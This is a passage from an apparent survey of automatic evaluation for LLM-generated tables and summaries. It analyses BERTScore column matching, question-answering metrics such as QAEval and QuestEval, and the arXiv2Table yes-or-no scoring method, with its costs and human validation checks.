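Padmakumar and colleagues also changed the score. Each column in their schemas has a name, a definition and an output format, such as "integer values". They join the three into one text and compare each generated column with each reference column using BERTScore. As in DecontextEval, two columns match if their similarity is above a threshold, but here the threshold varies from 0.40 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. They calculate precision, recall and F1 at every step, plot each against the threshold, and report the area under the curve, which amounts to averaging over all the thresholds. They start at 0.40 because almost every reference column has a match there, so lower values would not help to separate good schemas from bad ones.

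The choice of threshold can change which schema scores higher. Suppose a reference table has two columns. Their closest matches in schema X have similarities of 0.90 and 0.60, and their closest matches in schema Y both have similarities of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.70, Y recovers both reference columns and X recovers one. With a threshold of 0.80, X still recovers one and Y recovers neither.

Averaging across thresholds removes the need to choose one and to hand-check matches for setting it. It also prevents a system from ranking above others only because it does well at a single threshold.

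It does so, however, by no longer deciding whether two columns match. A reference column whose best similarity is s counts as recovered at every threshold between 0.40 and s, so it adds s − 0.40 to the area. If there are M reference columns bⱼ and no best similarity is below 0.40, then

recall area = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(aᵢ, bⱼ) − 0.40

Apart from the constant, this is the recall formula that Wu and colleagues used for triples, applied to columns instead. X and Y both score 0.35. Suppose X's 0.90 similarity is a true match, while Y's two columns are near misses, such as the number of training videos where the reference has the number of test videos. X is then the better schema despite the tie. With a well-chosen threshold of 0.80, X would have scored higher.

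The score therefore gives partial credit to columns that are only related. It also includes thresholds too low to show that two columns are the same, such as 0.40, where nearly everything matches. Stock phrases in the definitions and output formats may raise the similarity further, because two unrelated columns can both have "string values" as their format.

The numbers are also hard to interpret. The curve never rises above 1 and spans a range of 0.60, so the area under it is at most 0.60. GPT-4o's recall area of 0.28 with intents implies an average best similarity of about 0.68, but that average doesn't show how many columns it recovered. For DecontextEval, at least, people checked the matches to measure precision. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore may not fully capture meaning, but they considered expert evaluation too expensive at this scale.

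### How much the intents help

This table gives the F1 areas for two models. Both models received the papers' titles and abstracts in every case, plus some further guidance in the last two columns.

| Model | Titles and abstracts only | Plus caption and passages | Plus intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.181 | 0.221 | 0.267 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.190 | 0.237 | 0.241 |

Intents raised F1 by 0.086 for GPT-4o and by 0.050 for Claude. Comparing intents with the caption and passages is fairer, because those also give a model some information about the table's purpose. Intents still raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.045 over these, but they raised Claude's by only 0.004 and slightly lowered its precision. GPT-4o may have benefited from intents written in its own style, though two models are too few to tell.

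The larger problem is that GPT-4o had seen the reference table when it wrote the intents. The model that chose among them was told to favour intents highly specific to the table's information, which makes the chosen ones more likely to hint at the column headings. One intent was to compare a set of datasets "in terms of size and availability", and the schema generated from it included "Dataset Size" and "Data Availability". A real researcher might well ask for that, but if the reference table has those columns, the model has copied them from the intent instead of working out what to compare.

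In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-4o read a generated schema alongside the reference and wrote a single piece of feedback, with instructions not to reveal that a reference existed. Revising the schema to follow this feedback raised F1 from 0.267 to 0.307. When GPT-4o wrote its feedback without seeing the reference, F1 fell slightly to 0.263. Some of the gain from intents could also come from hints about the reference, and the published scores don't separate this from the benefit of knowing the table's purpose.

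An intent also can't fix a poor reference table. Padmakumar and colleagues read the 370 tables that had at least five papers and four columns. They discarded a table if its caption gave away its contents, or if at least half its columns were generic, such as the year of publication, or impossible to fill from the papers, which left 170 tables. Generic columns inflate a model's score because they are easy to guess, and impossible ones lower even a good model's score. On 100 of the remaining tables, GPT-4o's F1 with intents was 0.297, up from 0.267 on the full collection.

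Wang and colleagues independently wrote requests for the same collection of tables and took more care over leaks. They had GPT-4o rewrite each caption as a request without naming columns or values, then discarded or rewrote any request that an automatic check found had revealed them. They also replaced embedding similarity with yes-or-no questions. The choice of score may affect which systems look best. Their method of building a schema in batches beat simpler prompts on their own score, but when Padmakumar and colleagues adapted it, its F1 area was lower than that of a single prompt.

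## Question-answering scores for prose summaries

Similarity scores are a poor way to tell whether two differently worded columns mean the same thing, and researchers who evaluate news summaries had run into the same problem years earlier. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic QA-Based Approach for Text Summarization Evaluation*, suggested treating a text as a small knowledge base. They drew questions from the original documents and scored a summary by the share of those questions that a program could answer from it.

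They tried this on 45 topics with 25 documents each. Their question generator, which rearranged sentences by grammatical rules, produced over a thousand questions per topic. Across ten summarization systems, the scores had Pearson correlations of 0.51 to 0.84 with human ratings, depending on the settings, while ROUGE-2 reached 0.93. A good summary leaves out most of the source material, so a score that penalizes every omission will penalize good summaries too. Using only questions that contained the documents' main topic words raised one version's correlation from 0.64 to 0.84.

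Two papers in 2019 used fill-in-the-blank questions instead. *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) describes a score called APES, which makes questions from the reference summary by blanking out one name at a time. A sentence about Arsenal beating Burnley gives one question for each team. A reading-comprehension model then fills in the blanks by reading the candidate summary. On a set of news articles, the model filled in only 85.5% of the blanks correctly even when it read the reference summary.

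Names are also a narrow basis for a score. The summaries in one test collection, from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), averaged fewer than one name each, so Eyal and colleagues reported results only for the topic of investigations and trials. On that topic, APES had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with Pyramid scores, and ROUGE-L had 0.60. But Eyal and colleagues pooled summaries of different inputs to calculate these correlations. When Deutsch and colleagues calculated the standard summary-level correlation instead, APES still had 0.61, but the versions of ROUGE had 0.70 to 0.74.

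Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, made their fill-in-the-blank questions from the source article, so they needed no reference summary. Their score, SummaQA, came closest to readers' choices in the study by Cachola and colleagues. Its Spearman correlation with relevance ratings was 0.31 when it used the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The correlation was 0.20, close to ROUGE's 0.18, when it used word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

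### QAEval step by step

Deutsch and colleagues returned to the reference but wrote full questions about any noun phrase. Their score, QAEval, has five steps:

1. **Choose the answers.** A program picks out the short noun phrases in the reference. If a sentence reports attacks on several churches in Baghdad, the phrases are "several churches" and "Baghdad".
2. **Write the questions.** A version of BART turns the sentence into a question for each phrase, such as "What has been attacked in Baghdad?"
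3. **Answer them.** A second model, ELECTRA, reads only the candidate. It either copies out a short answer or declares the question unanswerable.
4. **Verify the answers.** Exact match or word-level F1 compares each answer with the original phrase. An unanswerable question scores 0.
5. **Average the results.**

For n questions with expected answers aᵢ and answers âᵢ from the candidate, the score is

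QAEval = (1/n) Σᵢ match(aᵢ, âᵢ)

The first step limits what the score can detect. To measure this limit, one of the researchers wrote 801 questions for 20 reference summaries and compared them with the content units that experts had marked using the Pyramid Method. Short noun phrases gave about 29 questions per summary and covered 91% of the units. Names alone gave about 12 questions per summary and covered 57%, which helps explain the weakness of APES.

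This table gives Kendall's tau between several scores and experts' ratings of the summaries. The TAC data covers more than 50 summarization systems each year, with four references per input. The CNN/Daily Mail data covers 16 systems, with one reference per article.

| Score | TAC 2008, systems | TAC 2008, summaries | TAC 2009, systems | TAC 2009, summaries | CNN/Daily Mail, systems | CNN/Daily Mail, summaries |
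|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| APES | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| QAEval, exact match | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| QAEval, word F1 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.22 |

QAEval is better than ROUGE at ranking systems, especially on CNN/Daily Mail. At scoring single summaries, it is slightly worse than ROUGE on TAC and about level with ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail. Deutsch and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of questions. On TAC, a single summary is scored on about 110 questions, many of them wrongly answered or marked. A system's average is based on more than 5,000, so the errors largely cancel out. The number of references matters for the same reason, and most generated tables have only one. With one reference instead of four,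 QAEval's summary-level Pearson correlation on TAC 2008 fell from 0.46 to about 0.31.

### How much answering and marking cost

To find where the errors came from, a researcher answered about 2,900 of the TAC questions by hand. Only 14% had an answer in the candidate. ELECTRA was poor at recognizing which ones did, with an F1 of 52, compared with 92 on the Wikipedia passages of its standard test. When it correctly recognized that a question had an answer, a person judged the answer it gave correct 84% of the time. Only 31% of these answers matched the reference exactly, because the reference and the candidate often described the same thing in different words.

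Deutsch and colleagues then replaced each model with a person and recalculated the summary-level Spearman correlations:

| Who answers | Who marks | TAC 2008 | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Word F1 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Person | Word F1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Model | Person | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Person | Person | 0.62 | 0.21 |

On TAC, better marking helped more than better answering, and the two together brought the score close to the 0.69 of the Pyramid Method, in which people do every step. The TAC figures cover only four systems and ten inputs, and none of the differences is statistically significant. On CNN/Daily Mail, human answers and marking made no consistent difference, perhaps because its summaries are worded more like the references and ELECTRA made fewer mistakes.

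BART's questions did as well as versions an expert rewrote by hand for scoring single summaries, and slightly better for ranking systems, although they were wordy and tended to copy irrelevant dates and clauses from the reference. The extra words may have given ELECTRA more to match against the candidate summary.

### Questions in both directions

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, dispensed with the reference and compared the candidate directly with its source document. Questions from the candidate, answered from the source, test whether what the candidate says is true. Questions from the source, answered from the candidate, test whether it includes what matters. For a source D and a candidate C:

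precision = average over questions from C of F1(answer from D, answer in C)

recall = Σ w(q) × P(q is answerable from C) / Σ w(q), summed over questions q from D

The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall ignores whether an answer is correct, so that "ACL" isn't marked wrong where the source has "Association for Computational Linguistics". If candidate S were written as prose, its two swapped sizes would lower its precision, because the source gives a different size for Alpha, but not its recall, because a question about Alpha's size would still have an answer.

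The weight w(q) is the probability that a question is important, as estimated by a small model trained on human summaries. In training, a question counts as important if the human summary answers it. QuestEval therefore needs no reference for the text it scores, but its weights depend on what earlier editors chose to include. The weights made little difference on SummEval, the collection of rated CNN/Daily Mail summaries used above, where they raised the average summary-level Pearson correlation from 0.331 to 0.335. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore each averaged 0.118 with one reference and about twice that with eleven.

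Combining precision and recall gave a better balance than using either alone. Precision alone had a correlation of 0.47 with ratings of factual consistency but only 0.22 with ratings of relevance. The corresponding correlations were 0.31 and 0.38 for recall alone, and 0.42 and 0.39 for the full score.

Tables were harder because the models had been trained to ask and answer questions about prose. In *Data-QuestEval*, Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021) solved this for systems that describe a table in words, the reverse of text-to-table generation. They took existing pairs of tables and descriptions and used a text model to write questions and answers from each description. They then paired these questions and answers with the matching tables to train new models to read tables written out as text. They scored answers with BERTScore instead of word overlap because "Place of birth: France"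 in a table may become "French" in a sentence.

On WebNLG, which has short descriptions of small sets of facts, *Data-QuestEval* reached a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with ratings of whether the text gave the right meaning, compared with 0.61 for BERTScore. On the larger tables of WikiBio, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.08. Questioning the table directly worked slightly better than questioning a reference description on both datasets. However, the models were trained on questions from descriptions, so they had little training on facts that descriptions tend to omit. Other researchers have since applied QuestEval to generated tables.

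### What larger models fix

Many of these errors came from small models working on unfamiliar kinds of text, and LLMs make far fewer of them. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to write questions in both directions and answer them. Three people checked samples of its work and found that 98% of the questions were answerable from the document and 99% of the answers were factually consistent.

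The resulting scores also agreed better with human ratings. For coverage of government reports, Kendall's tau was 0.52, compared with −0.36 for QuestEval. For patents, it was 0.74, compared with 0.11 for QuestEval and 0.53 for SummaQA. These figures are less reliable than they look because the patent data has only six summarization systems and the government data has 12 systems and 17 documents. Nguyen and colleagues also compared their score only with older question-based scores, so the results don't show whether it beats ROUGE or an LLM that rates summaries directly. They report a tau of exactly 0 for QAEval's coverage score on SummEval, where Deutsch and colleagues had found 0.77 against the relevance ratings. Nguyen and colleagues may not have run QAEval as its designers intended.

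*QEVA* (2026) extends the method to summaries of narrative videos. Its scores also agreed with human ratings better than the other scores it was compared with, including direct ratings by a model given the video.

### Which questions to ask

The people who checked the questions in *LongSumEval* judged that 92% asked for key information, but that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address. Tau also varied with the number of questions, in no obvious pattern. For summaries of scientific papers, it was 0.67 with three to six questions, 0.39 with nine to fifteen and 0.58 with twelve to eighteen. With only 12 systems, much of this variation could be chance, but a single reported correlation may still be partly due to a lucky choice of settings.

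In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) measured more directly how much automating the questions worsens the scores. They paid people to write questions and answers about each verb in 500 reference summaries, such as who developed something and what they developed. For 50 of the articles, people then judged which of these facts appeared in summaries from ten systems. The next table gives Kendall's tau between these human scores and several automatic ones.

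| Score | Systems | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written questions, GPT-4o as judge | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Model-written questions, GPT-4o as judge | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| BERTScore | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Replacing the human questions lowered both correlations. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because the first score uses the same questions as the human scores it is meant to predict. The drop is consistent with the earlier finding that an expert's questions did no better than BART's. In that test, the expert and BART wrote questions for the same answer phrases, so only the wording differed. Here the model could also ask about different facts.

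The question writer in the second row was a small model trained for this format, not an LLM. Zhang and colleagues chose it because its questions were closer to the human-written ones than GPT-4o's. They measured closeness with metrics including ROUGE-L and BERTScore, so GPT-4o may have scored lower for good questions in a different style.

No single set of questions will suit every reader. QuestEval notes that a buyer and a seller may want different information from the same contract. It lets users change how the questions are weighted, but someone still has to choose the weights.

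### Marking a paraphrase

Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, give an example where the reference has "emergency responders" and the candidate has "paramedics". Exact match and word F1 score this answer 0. BERTScore gives it 0.20, and LERC, a small model trained on 40,000 human judgments of answers, gives it 0.62.

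LERC was the most reliable marker overall. On 200 hand-checked answers from SummEval, it was right 88% of the time, compared with about 80% for word F1. Yet using it in QAEval raised the summary-level tau only from 0.22 to 0.24, while accepting every answer without checking gave 0.26. Deutsch and Roth attribute this to the summaries in SummEval, which rarely contain false statements, so if a summary answers a question at all, the answer is probably right. That won't hold for tables with misplaced values. Without checking, candidate S would get full marks for its swapped sizes.

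LLM-based scores still have this problem. *LongSumEval* uses an LLM to write and answer its questions, but compares the answers by word overlap or embeddings. On SummEval's ratings of factual consistency, a simple string comparison reached a tau of 0.68 and embeddings reached 0.33, even though embeddings should handle paraphrase better.

*QAPyramid* gives the judge both the question and the expected answer and asks whether the summary contains that fact, so answers don't have to be marked in a separate step. GPT-4o, given five examples, agreed with the human majority at an F1 of 85. A much smaller model trained to recognize entailment did nearly as well on this narrow task, reaching 82.

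### When there is no answer

QAEval gives a missing fact and a false one the same score of zero, though a reader would usually prefer an empty cell to a wrong number. The answering model may also mark a question unanswerable because it overlooked the answer. In *LongSumEval*, the model found no answer to about a quarter of the checked questions, and people judged that it was wrong in 12.5% of those cases. These errors make up only about 3% of all its answers, but each one makes a summary look less complete than it is.

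Question-answering scores can mark a correct detail as an error when the question repeats an unsupported claim from the summary. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) describes a summary that correctly says someone collects matchbox labels but adds an unsupported claim that they have done so for 15 years. A question written from this summary asks what the person has been collecting for 15 years. The source doesn't contain an answer, so the scoring method marks the matchbox labels as an error too.

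In one set of faulty summaries, 45% of QuestEval's questions copied unsupported details from the summary. QuestEval correctly accepted 56% of accurate phrases when the question contained no copied errors, but only 31% when it did. A simple check of whether each word appeared in the source was better at locating errors. Stronger models would not solve the problem of copied errors, since even a perfect answerer should say that a question containing an unsupported detail has no answer. Having people write the questions did not solve it either. Shorter questions copied fewer errors but were often too vague to answer.

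Questions based on a trusted reference don't repeat the candidate summary's errors, but they can include details that the candidate leaves out. Given the question "Who filed a lawsuit on 7 January?", a strict answerer may reject a summary that names the person but not the date.

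## Yes-or-no questions written from a reference table: the arXiv2Table method

Writing questions about a table is easier than writing them about a news story, because each cell holds one short fact identified by its row and column. This leaves less room for the stray dates and clauses that appeared in QAEval's questions. *Can LLMs Generate Tabular Summaries of Science Papers?* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) also uses only yes-or-no questions, so no separate program has to mark free-text answers.

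The arXiv2Table benchmark uses 1,957 tables from Newman and colleagues' collection as references. For each table, a system receives a written request and a set of papers, some of which don't belong in the table. It has to select the relevant papers, choose the columns and fill in the cells.

Wang and colleagues looked for papers that don't belong in each table by ranking the rest of the collection by how closely each title and abstract resembled the request and the table's own papers. Annotators with research experience in computer science then judged whether to exclude the ten closest papers for each table. They initially agreed 94% of the time, and the finished benchmark has about five papers per table that don't belong.

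GPT-4o wrote the requests from the tables and their captions. Only 0.7% of the requests share a word with the table's headings, compared with 5.2% of the captions. Some requests may still reveal a lot about what the table contains. The paper's picture of its annotation screen shows a request for the numbers of entities, relations and timestamps, and of triplets for training, validation and testing, which are exactly the table's six columns.

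### From a table to a list of questions

The revised version of the paper sets out the scoring procedure in most detail:

1. A language model rewrites both tables as plain grids, with one row of headings, one row per paper and "N/A" in the empty cells. It may not infer new columns or values.
2. It matches headings in the candidate to equivalent headings in the reference, such as "Data" and "Dataset". The prompt allows synonyms but not headings that differ in meaning, and the model has to justify each match.
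3. GPT-4o writes questions from the reference. There is one for every column, such as "Is Dataset included in the table schema?", and one for every cell. Ten more compare pairs of cells chosen at random, for instance by asking whether one model uses more evaluation metrics than another.
4. The model removes questions that are badly formed, repeated, trivially true or false, or impossible to answer with yes or no.
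5. It answers the remaining questions from the candidate. If the information is missing or different, the answer is "no".

Recall is the share of "yes" answers. For precision, the model writes questions from the candidate and answers them from the reference:

recall = "yes" answers from the candidate / questions written from the reference

precision = "yes" answers from the reference / questions written from the candidate

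Wang and colleagues calculate both for columns, cells and comparisons separately, combine each pair into F1, and average the three F1 scores.

In the standard run, step 5 is less strict than it sounds, because GPT-4o writes and answers the recall questions in response to a single prompt and can still see the reference table while it answers from the candidate. Wang and colleagues use a second prompt, containing only the candidate and the questions, for checks in which one model writes the questions and another answers them.

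### The two invented tables again

The invented reference table gives the sizes and tasks of two video datasets, Alpha and Beta. The dataset names identify the rows, which leaves two columns and four cells to ask about. The only comparison that makes sense is between the two sizes, because the tasks have no order.

| Question from the reference | Candidate R | Candidate S |
|---|---|---|
| Is size in the schema? | yes | yes |
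| Is task in the schema? | yes | yes |
| Is 585 the size of Alpha? | yes | no |
| Is quality the task of Alpha? | yes | yes |
| Is 1200 the size of Beta? | yes | no |
| Is recognition the task of Beta? | yes | yes |
| Is Beta larger than Alpha? | yes | no |

All 7 questions can be answered correctly from R, the good table with renamed headings, but only 4 of 7 can from S, which swaps the sizes. Precision is the same as recall for each table. For example, the questions written from S would include whether Alpha's size is 1200 and whether Alpha is the larger dataset, and the reference table contradicts both. The average of the three F1 scores is 1.00 for R and 0.50 for S, so the method ranks the two tables correctly.

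R's perfect score depends on the model accepting "Purpose" as "Task" and "Number of videos" as "Size". If it rejects only "Purpose", R loses one column question and two cell questions, and ties with S at 4 of 7. If it rejects both, R scores zero, as it did under exact match. Differences in wording still matter, but a language model now has to resolve them. Llama 3 did this badly when Newman and colleagues asked it to match columns. GPT-4o appears to do it much better, since experts accepted at least 97% of its sampled answers for each kind of question.

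A pair of tables in the paper shows almost the same problem. The reference describes two image datasets under the headings "Tasks", "#Categories" and "Evaluation Metric". The generated table has "Dataset Purpose", "Number of Classes" and three other columns. Most readers would match these two headings to "Tasks" and "#Categories". Schema recall is then 2 out of 3, because the generated table has no column for the evaluation metric. For one dataset, the reference has only "face" under "Tasks", while the generated table has "Face recognition across variations".

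### Results with GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of building a table, each with five models:

- The simplest puts all the papers into one prompt. This often exceeds the length a model can read, and with Llama 3.3 it produced a complete table only 48% of the time.
- Another makes a separate table for each paper and merges columns whose headings are identical.
- Newman and colleagues' method chooses papers and columns from titles and abstracts, then fills in each row from the full text.
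- The new method first condenses each paper into a paragraph of details relevant to the request. It works through these paragraphs in random batches of four, revising the choice of papers and columns after each batch, and goes through the whole set five times. At the end it checks the values against the full papers.

These are the percentages for GPT-4o:

| Method | Schema recall | Schema precision | Schema F1 | Cell F1 | Comparison F1 |
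|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers in one prompt | 43.2 | 35.8 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| One paper at a time | 68.0 | 34.2 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 24.6 |
| Newman and colleagues | 47.9 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 43.6 | 38.4 |
| Iterative batches | 59.4 | 51.5 | 55.2 | 54.5 | 50.3 |

Working on one paper at a time gives the highest schema recall because it produces the most columns. But only about a third of those columns are in the reference, and the method's schema F1 is slightly below that of Newman and colleagues' method, so comparing the two on recall alone would be misleading.

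The iterative method has the highest F1 for columns, cells and comparisons. With each of the five models, its average F1 is 9 to 12 points higher than that of Newman and colleagues' method. The lead is large, but the same people designed both the method and the score.

All four methods do worse on comparisons than on cells. This drop alone is weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle to preserve relationships between values, because a comparison depends on two cells and some drop is expected. With GPT-4o, the iterative method's cell recall was 66.7%. If it recovered cells independently, both cells in a pair would be present only 44% of the time, but its comparison recall was 55.7%. Recall is probably higher than 44% because errors cluster, since a missing paper or column removes many cells together, and because a slightly wrong number can still leave two values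 in the right order.

Cell recall (66.7%) is also higher than schema recall (59.4%), which is odd because when a column is missing, its cells should be missing too. The iterative method left out about a quarter of the papers in the reference table, which should have lowered cell recall further.

One explanation is that the questions find information that the candidate table has put in a different column. In an earlier example, the reference had separate columns for data types such as images, video and audio, while the generated table had a single "Data Types" column. For the generated table, the answer to "Is Video included in the table schema?" would be "no", but the answer to a question about whether a particular dataset contains video could be "yes". That would be an advantage over matching columns in pairs. However, an answerer that is too lenient about cells would produce the same pattern,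 and one that can still see the reference might too. Differences in table size could also contribute, because large tables have many more cells per column. The published scores don't separate these explanations.

### "Yes" is always the right answer

GPT-4o writes each question so that "yes" is correct for the table it came from. An answerer that said "yes" to everything would give every candidate a perfect score, and a milder tendency to agree would distort the results in a predictable way. If the answerer wrongly says "yes" to a fraction e of the questions that deserve a "no", then

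measured score = true score + e × (1 − true score)

If e is 0.1, a true score of 40% becomes 46% and a true score of 60% becomes 64%. The weaker system gains more, so the gap between the two systems shrinks from 20 points to 18. The expert check suggests that e is small for GPT-4o, but a different answerer would need its own check.

Adding questions whose correct answer is "no" would be a simple remedy. For example, "Is Alpha's size 1200?" would get a correct "no" from R and a wrong "yes" from S. Such questions would also help with another problem. Like QAEval, this method scores a missing fact the same as a false one. A table that kept the "Size" heading but left both sizes blank would have a recall of 4 out of 7, the same as S. Precision should distinguish these two tables, as long as the model doesn't write questions about blank cells.

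### Comparisons that a table can't answer

Many of these tables can't supply ten comparisons. The median table in Newman and colleagues' collection has three papers and three columns, which allows only nine comparisons between cells in the same column. Many columns also contain names or descriptions that can't be ranked.

GPT-4o may have filled the gap with questions that weren't about the table. The first version of the paper lists questions it describes as randomly sampled from the evaluation. One asks whether GELU is smoother than ReLU (two functions used in neural networks), and another whether TPUs train a certain model faster than GPUs. A language model could answer "yes" to either from general knowledge, whatever the candidate table contained. The revised version replaces them with illustrative questions that are mostly about a table's contents, such as whether one method has a higher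 reported accuracy than another on a named test. It also adds the step that filters out trivial questions.

### Correct information that the reference lacks

The precision score penalizes anything that isn't in the reference table, even if it is true. The first version of the paper says that precision also captures "additional useful information not present in the ground-truth table", but the prompt in the revised version requires the answer "no" for all such content. The survey by Zhang and colleagues also describes the lack of credit for new content as part of the benchmark's design.

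For example, in the tables about image datasets, the three extra columns give the number of images, the number of subjects and the average number of images per subject. Wang and colleagues praise these columns in the first version as valuable additions. But if the model accepts only "Dataset Purpose" and "Number of Classes" as matches, the three columns lower the schema precision to 2 out of 5.

The stated reason for the rule is that it rejects "unsupported" entries. But a value can be missing from the reference table and still be well supported by the paper it describes. To tell the difference, an answerer would have to read the papers as well as the table, which would make scoring much more expensive.

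The written request partly addresses this objection, as the intents did for column matching. But if a request is vague enough to hide the reference's columns, other good schemas could also satisfy it. The request that listed all six columns makes precision fair, but it also makes choosing the columns trivial.

The rule can also affect how developers tune their systems. When Wang and colleagues ran the iterative method with GPT-4o for five rounds, its scores rose steadily for four, then improved more slowly or fell in the fifth. The researchers suggest that the tables had started to include values absent from the reference. Some of those values may have been wrong or irrelevant, but if they were correct and useful, a developer guided by the score would stop refining the tables just as they were becoming more informative.

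Repeated columns, by contrast, may not lower a table's score. If a candidate has columns called "Dataset", "Datasets used" and "Evaluation data", and the reference has one called "Dataset", a question about each of the three could get a "yes". The method that merges only identical headings is especially likely to produce such tables. The filter removes duplicate questions, but it may miss duplicates when the headings are worded differently.

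### Nobody uses the table

Like TabEval, this method measures shared information, because a language model checks whether two tables contain the same things. Wang and colleagues call it evaluation through utilization and say it assesses how useful a table is for tasks such as comparing papers. However, no researcher uses the table to choose a dataset or write a paragraph, and nobody measures whether a table with a better score would make that work faster or more accurate.

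The comparison questions come closest to real use, since people make these tables to compare papers. But the pairs are random, so a difference that would decide which dataset to use counts no more than a difference in publication year. Questions from researchers who needed the table would be a better test, though collecting them would take a lot of expert time, which Wang and colleagues set out to avoid.

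### What the questions cost

The average table has 3.65 papers and 3.56 columns, or about 13 cells. With one question per column, one per cell and ten comparisons, it needs about 27 questions. Over 1,957 tables, that is roughly 52,000 questions for each system. The reverse pass adds about as many if the candidate is the same size as the reference. The paper covers 20 combinations of model and method and runs each experiment twice, which takes about two million questions, not counting the reverse pass.

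A model can write or answer all the questions for a table at once, so scoring uses fewer tokens than these numbers suggest. A reasonable guess is 8,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens per table, including the reverse pass, or about 16 million and 8 million per system. The iterative method used about 118,000 tokens to build each table with Llama 3.3, so scoring a table takes perhaps a tenth as many tokens as building it.

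OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which comes to about $117 per system. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, costs $8 and $40. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, costs $0.10 and $0.50. The next table compares the question method with the alternatives at these prices.

| Way of scoring one system | Amount of work | Approximate cost |
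|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 2 million tokens | $0.04 |
| TabEval, unrolled by GPT-6.2 Sol | 330,000 pairs of statements | $16, plus computing time |
| Questions, GPT-6 Luna | 52,000 questions and the reverse pass | $5 |
| Questions, GPT-6.2 Sol | the same | $110 |
| Questions, GPT-6.2 Astra | the same | $440 |
| One human rater | 228 hours | $4,600 |

The embedding figure assumes 1,000 tokens for each pair of tables and OpenAI's cheapest embedding model, at $0.02 per million tokens. BERTScore would cost only the electricity. For TabEval, each table of 13 cells gives about 13 statements, so a pair of tables needs about 169 comparisons, which a small model can run locally. The $16 covers unrolling the candidates, at 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens each.

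The cost estimate for human rating is the roughest. It assumes seven minutes per table at $20 an hour. Annotators for arXiv2Table took a median of about seven minutes to decide whether a single paper belonged in a table, and rating a whole table would probably take at least that long. Checking agreement between raters requires a second rater, which would double the cost.

Using the discounted rate for jobs that can wait would roughly halve the cost of the Sol and Astra runs, while using a model that reasons at length before answering could multiply it. Either way, the question method costs far more than embeddings and far less than human raters. Most research groups can afford around $100 per system, but a developer who wanted to score a new version every hour would probably use a smaller model or a sample of the tables.

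Questions also scale better than TabEval's comparisons. The benchmark's tables have up to 35 papers and up to 13 columns. A table at both limits would have 455 cells and require 478 questions in one direction. Comparing every statement in it with every statement in an equally large candidate would take about 207,000 comparisons.

A more serious problem than the price is that OpenAI will shut down the paper's evaluator, a version of GPT-4o, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. A different model will then score new systems, so a difference of a few points from the published scores could reflect the change of evaluator. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to rescore the old tables, which for all 20 combinations would cost about $110 with GPT-6 Luna or $2,200 with GPT-6.2 Sol. Wang and colleagues list their reliance on GPT-4o as a limitation and suggest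 that future work repeat the process with open-source models, which researchers can keep and rerun indefinitely.

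## How experts checked the arXiv2Table questions and answers

The arXiv2Table score depends on the quality of GPT-4o's questions and answers, so Wang and colleagues had people check samples of both. They also had other models do GPT-4o's task to see whether the scores changed.

### Two checks by hand

In the first check, the paper's own authors acted as the computer science experts. They took a random sample of questions and judged whether each was firmly grounded in the table it came from and whether GPT-4o had answered it correctly from the other table.

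| Type of question | Grounded in the source table | Answered correctly from the target table |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Cells | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons | 98.5% | 97.0% |

Wang and colleagues report sampling 200 questions across all three types, but the percentages suggest 200 of each type. With about 67 questions per type, a single error would lower the figure to 98.5%, so 99.5% would be impossible. With 200 per type, 99.5% means one error and 97.0% means six.

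Six errors in 200 give a 95% confidence interval of 93.6% to 98.6% for the accuracy of the comparison answers. If the sample really had only 67 comparisons, the interval would be 89.8% to 99.2%. Both intervals treat the questions as independent, but questions about the same table can share a cause of error, such as a wrongly matched heading, so the true uncertainty is probably a little larger.

The first column of results matters because the method assumes that "yes" is the right answer for the source table. If Wang and colleagues applied the test strictly, questions that a table can't answer, such as whether GELU is smoother than ReLU, must be rare. But they had designed the score, and they were checking answers that GPT-4o had already given, which makes it easy to accept a plausible mistake. They don't report how many of them judged each question or how often they disagreed.

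The second check is more convincing on this point because people answered the questions themselves. For each of the four ways of building a table, Wang and colleagues sampled 300 questions and compared the human answers with GPT-4o's. They call this an expert assessment but identify the people who answered only as "human annotators". These annotators may have been graduate students in computer science, like the people who judged which papers belonged in each table.

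| Method | GPT-4o's "yes" rate | People's "yes" rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers in one prompt | 39.1% | 39.6% | 97.3% |
| One paper at a time | 57.1% | 57.3% | 98.2% |
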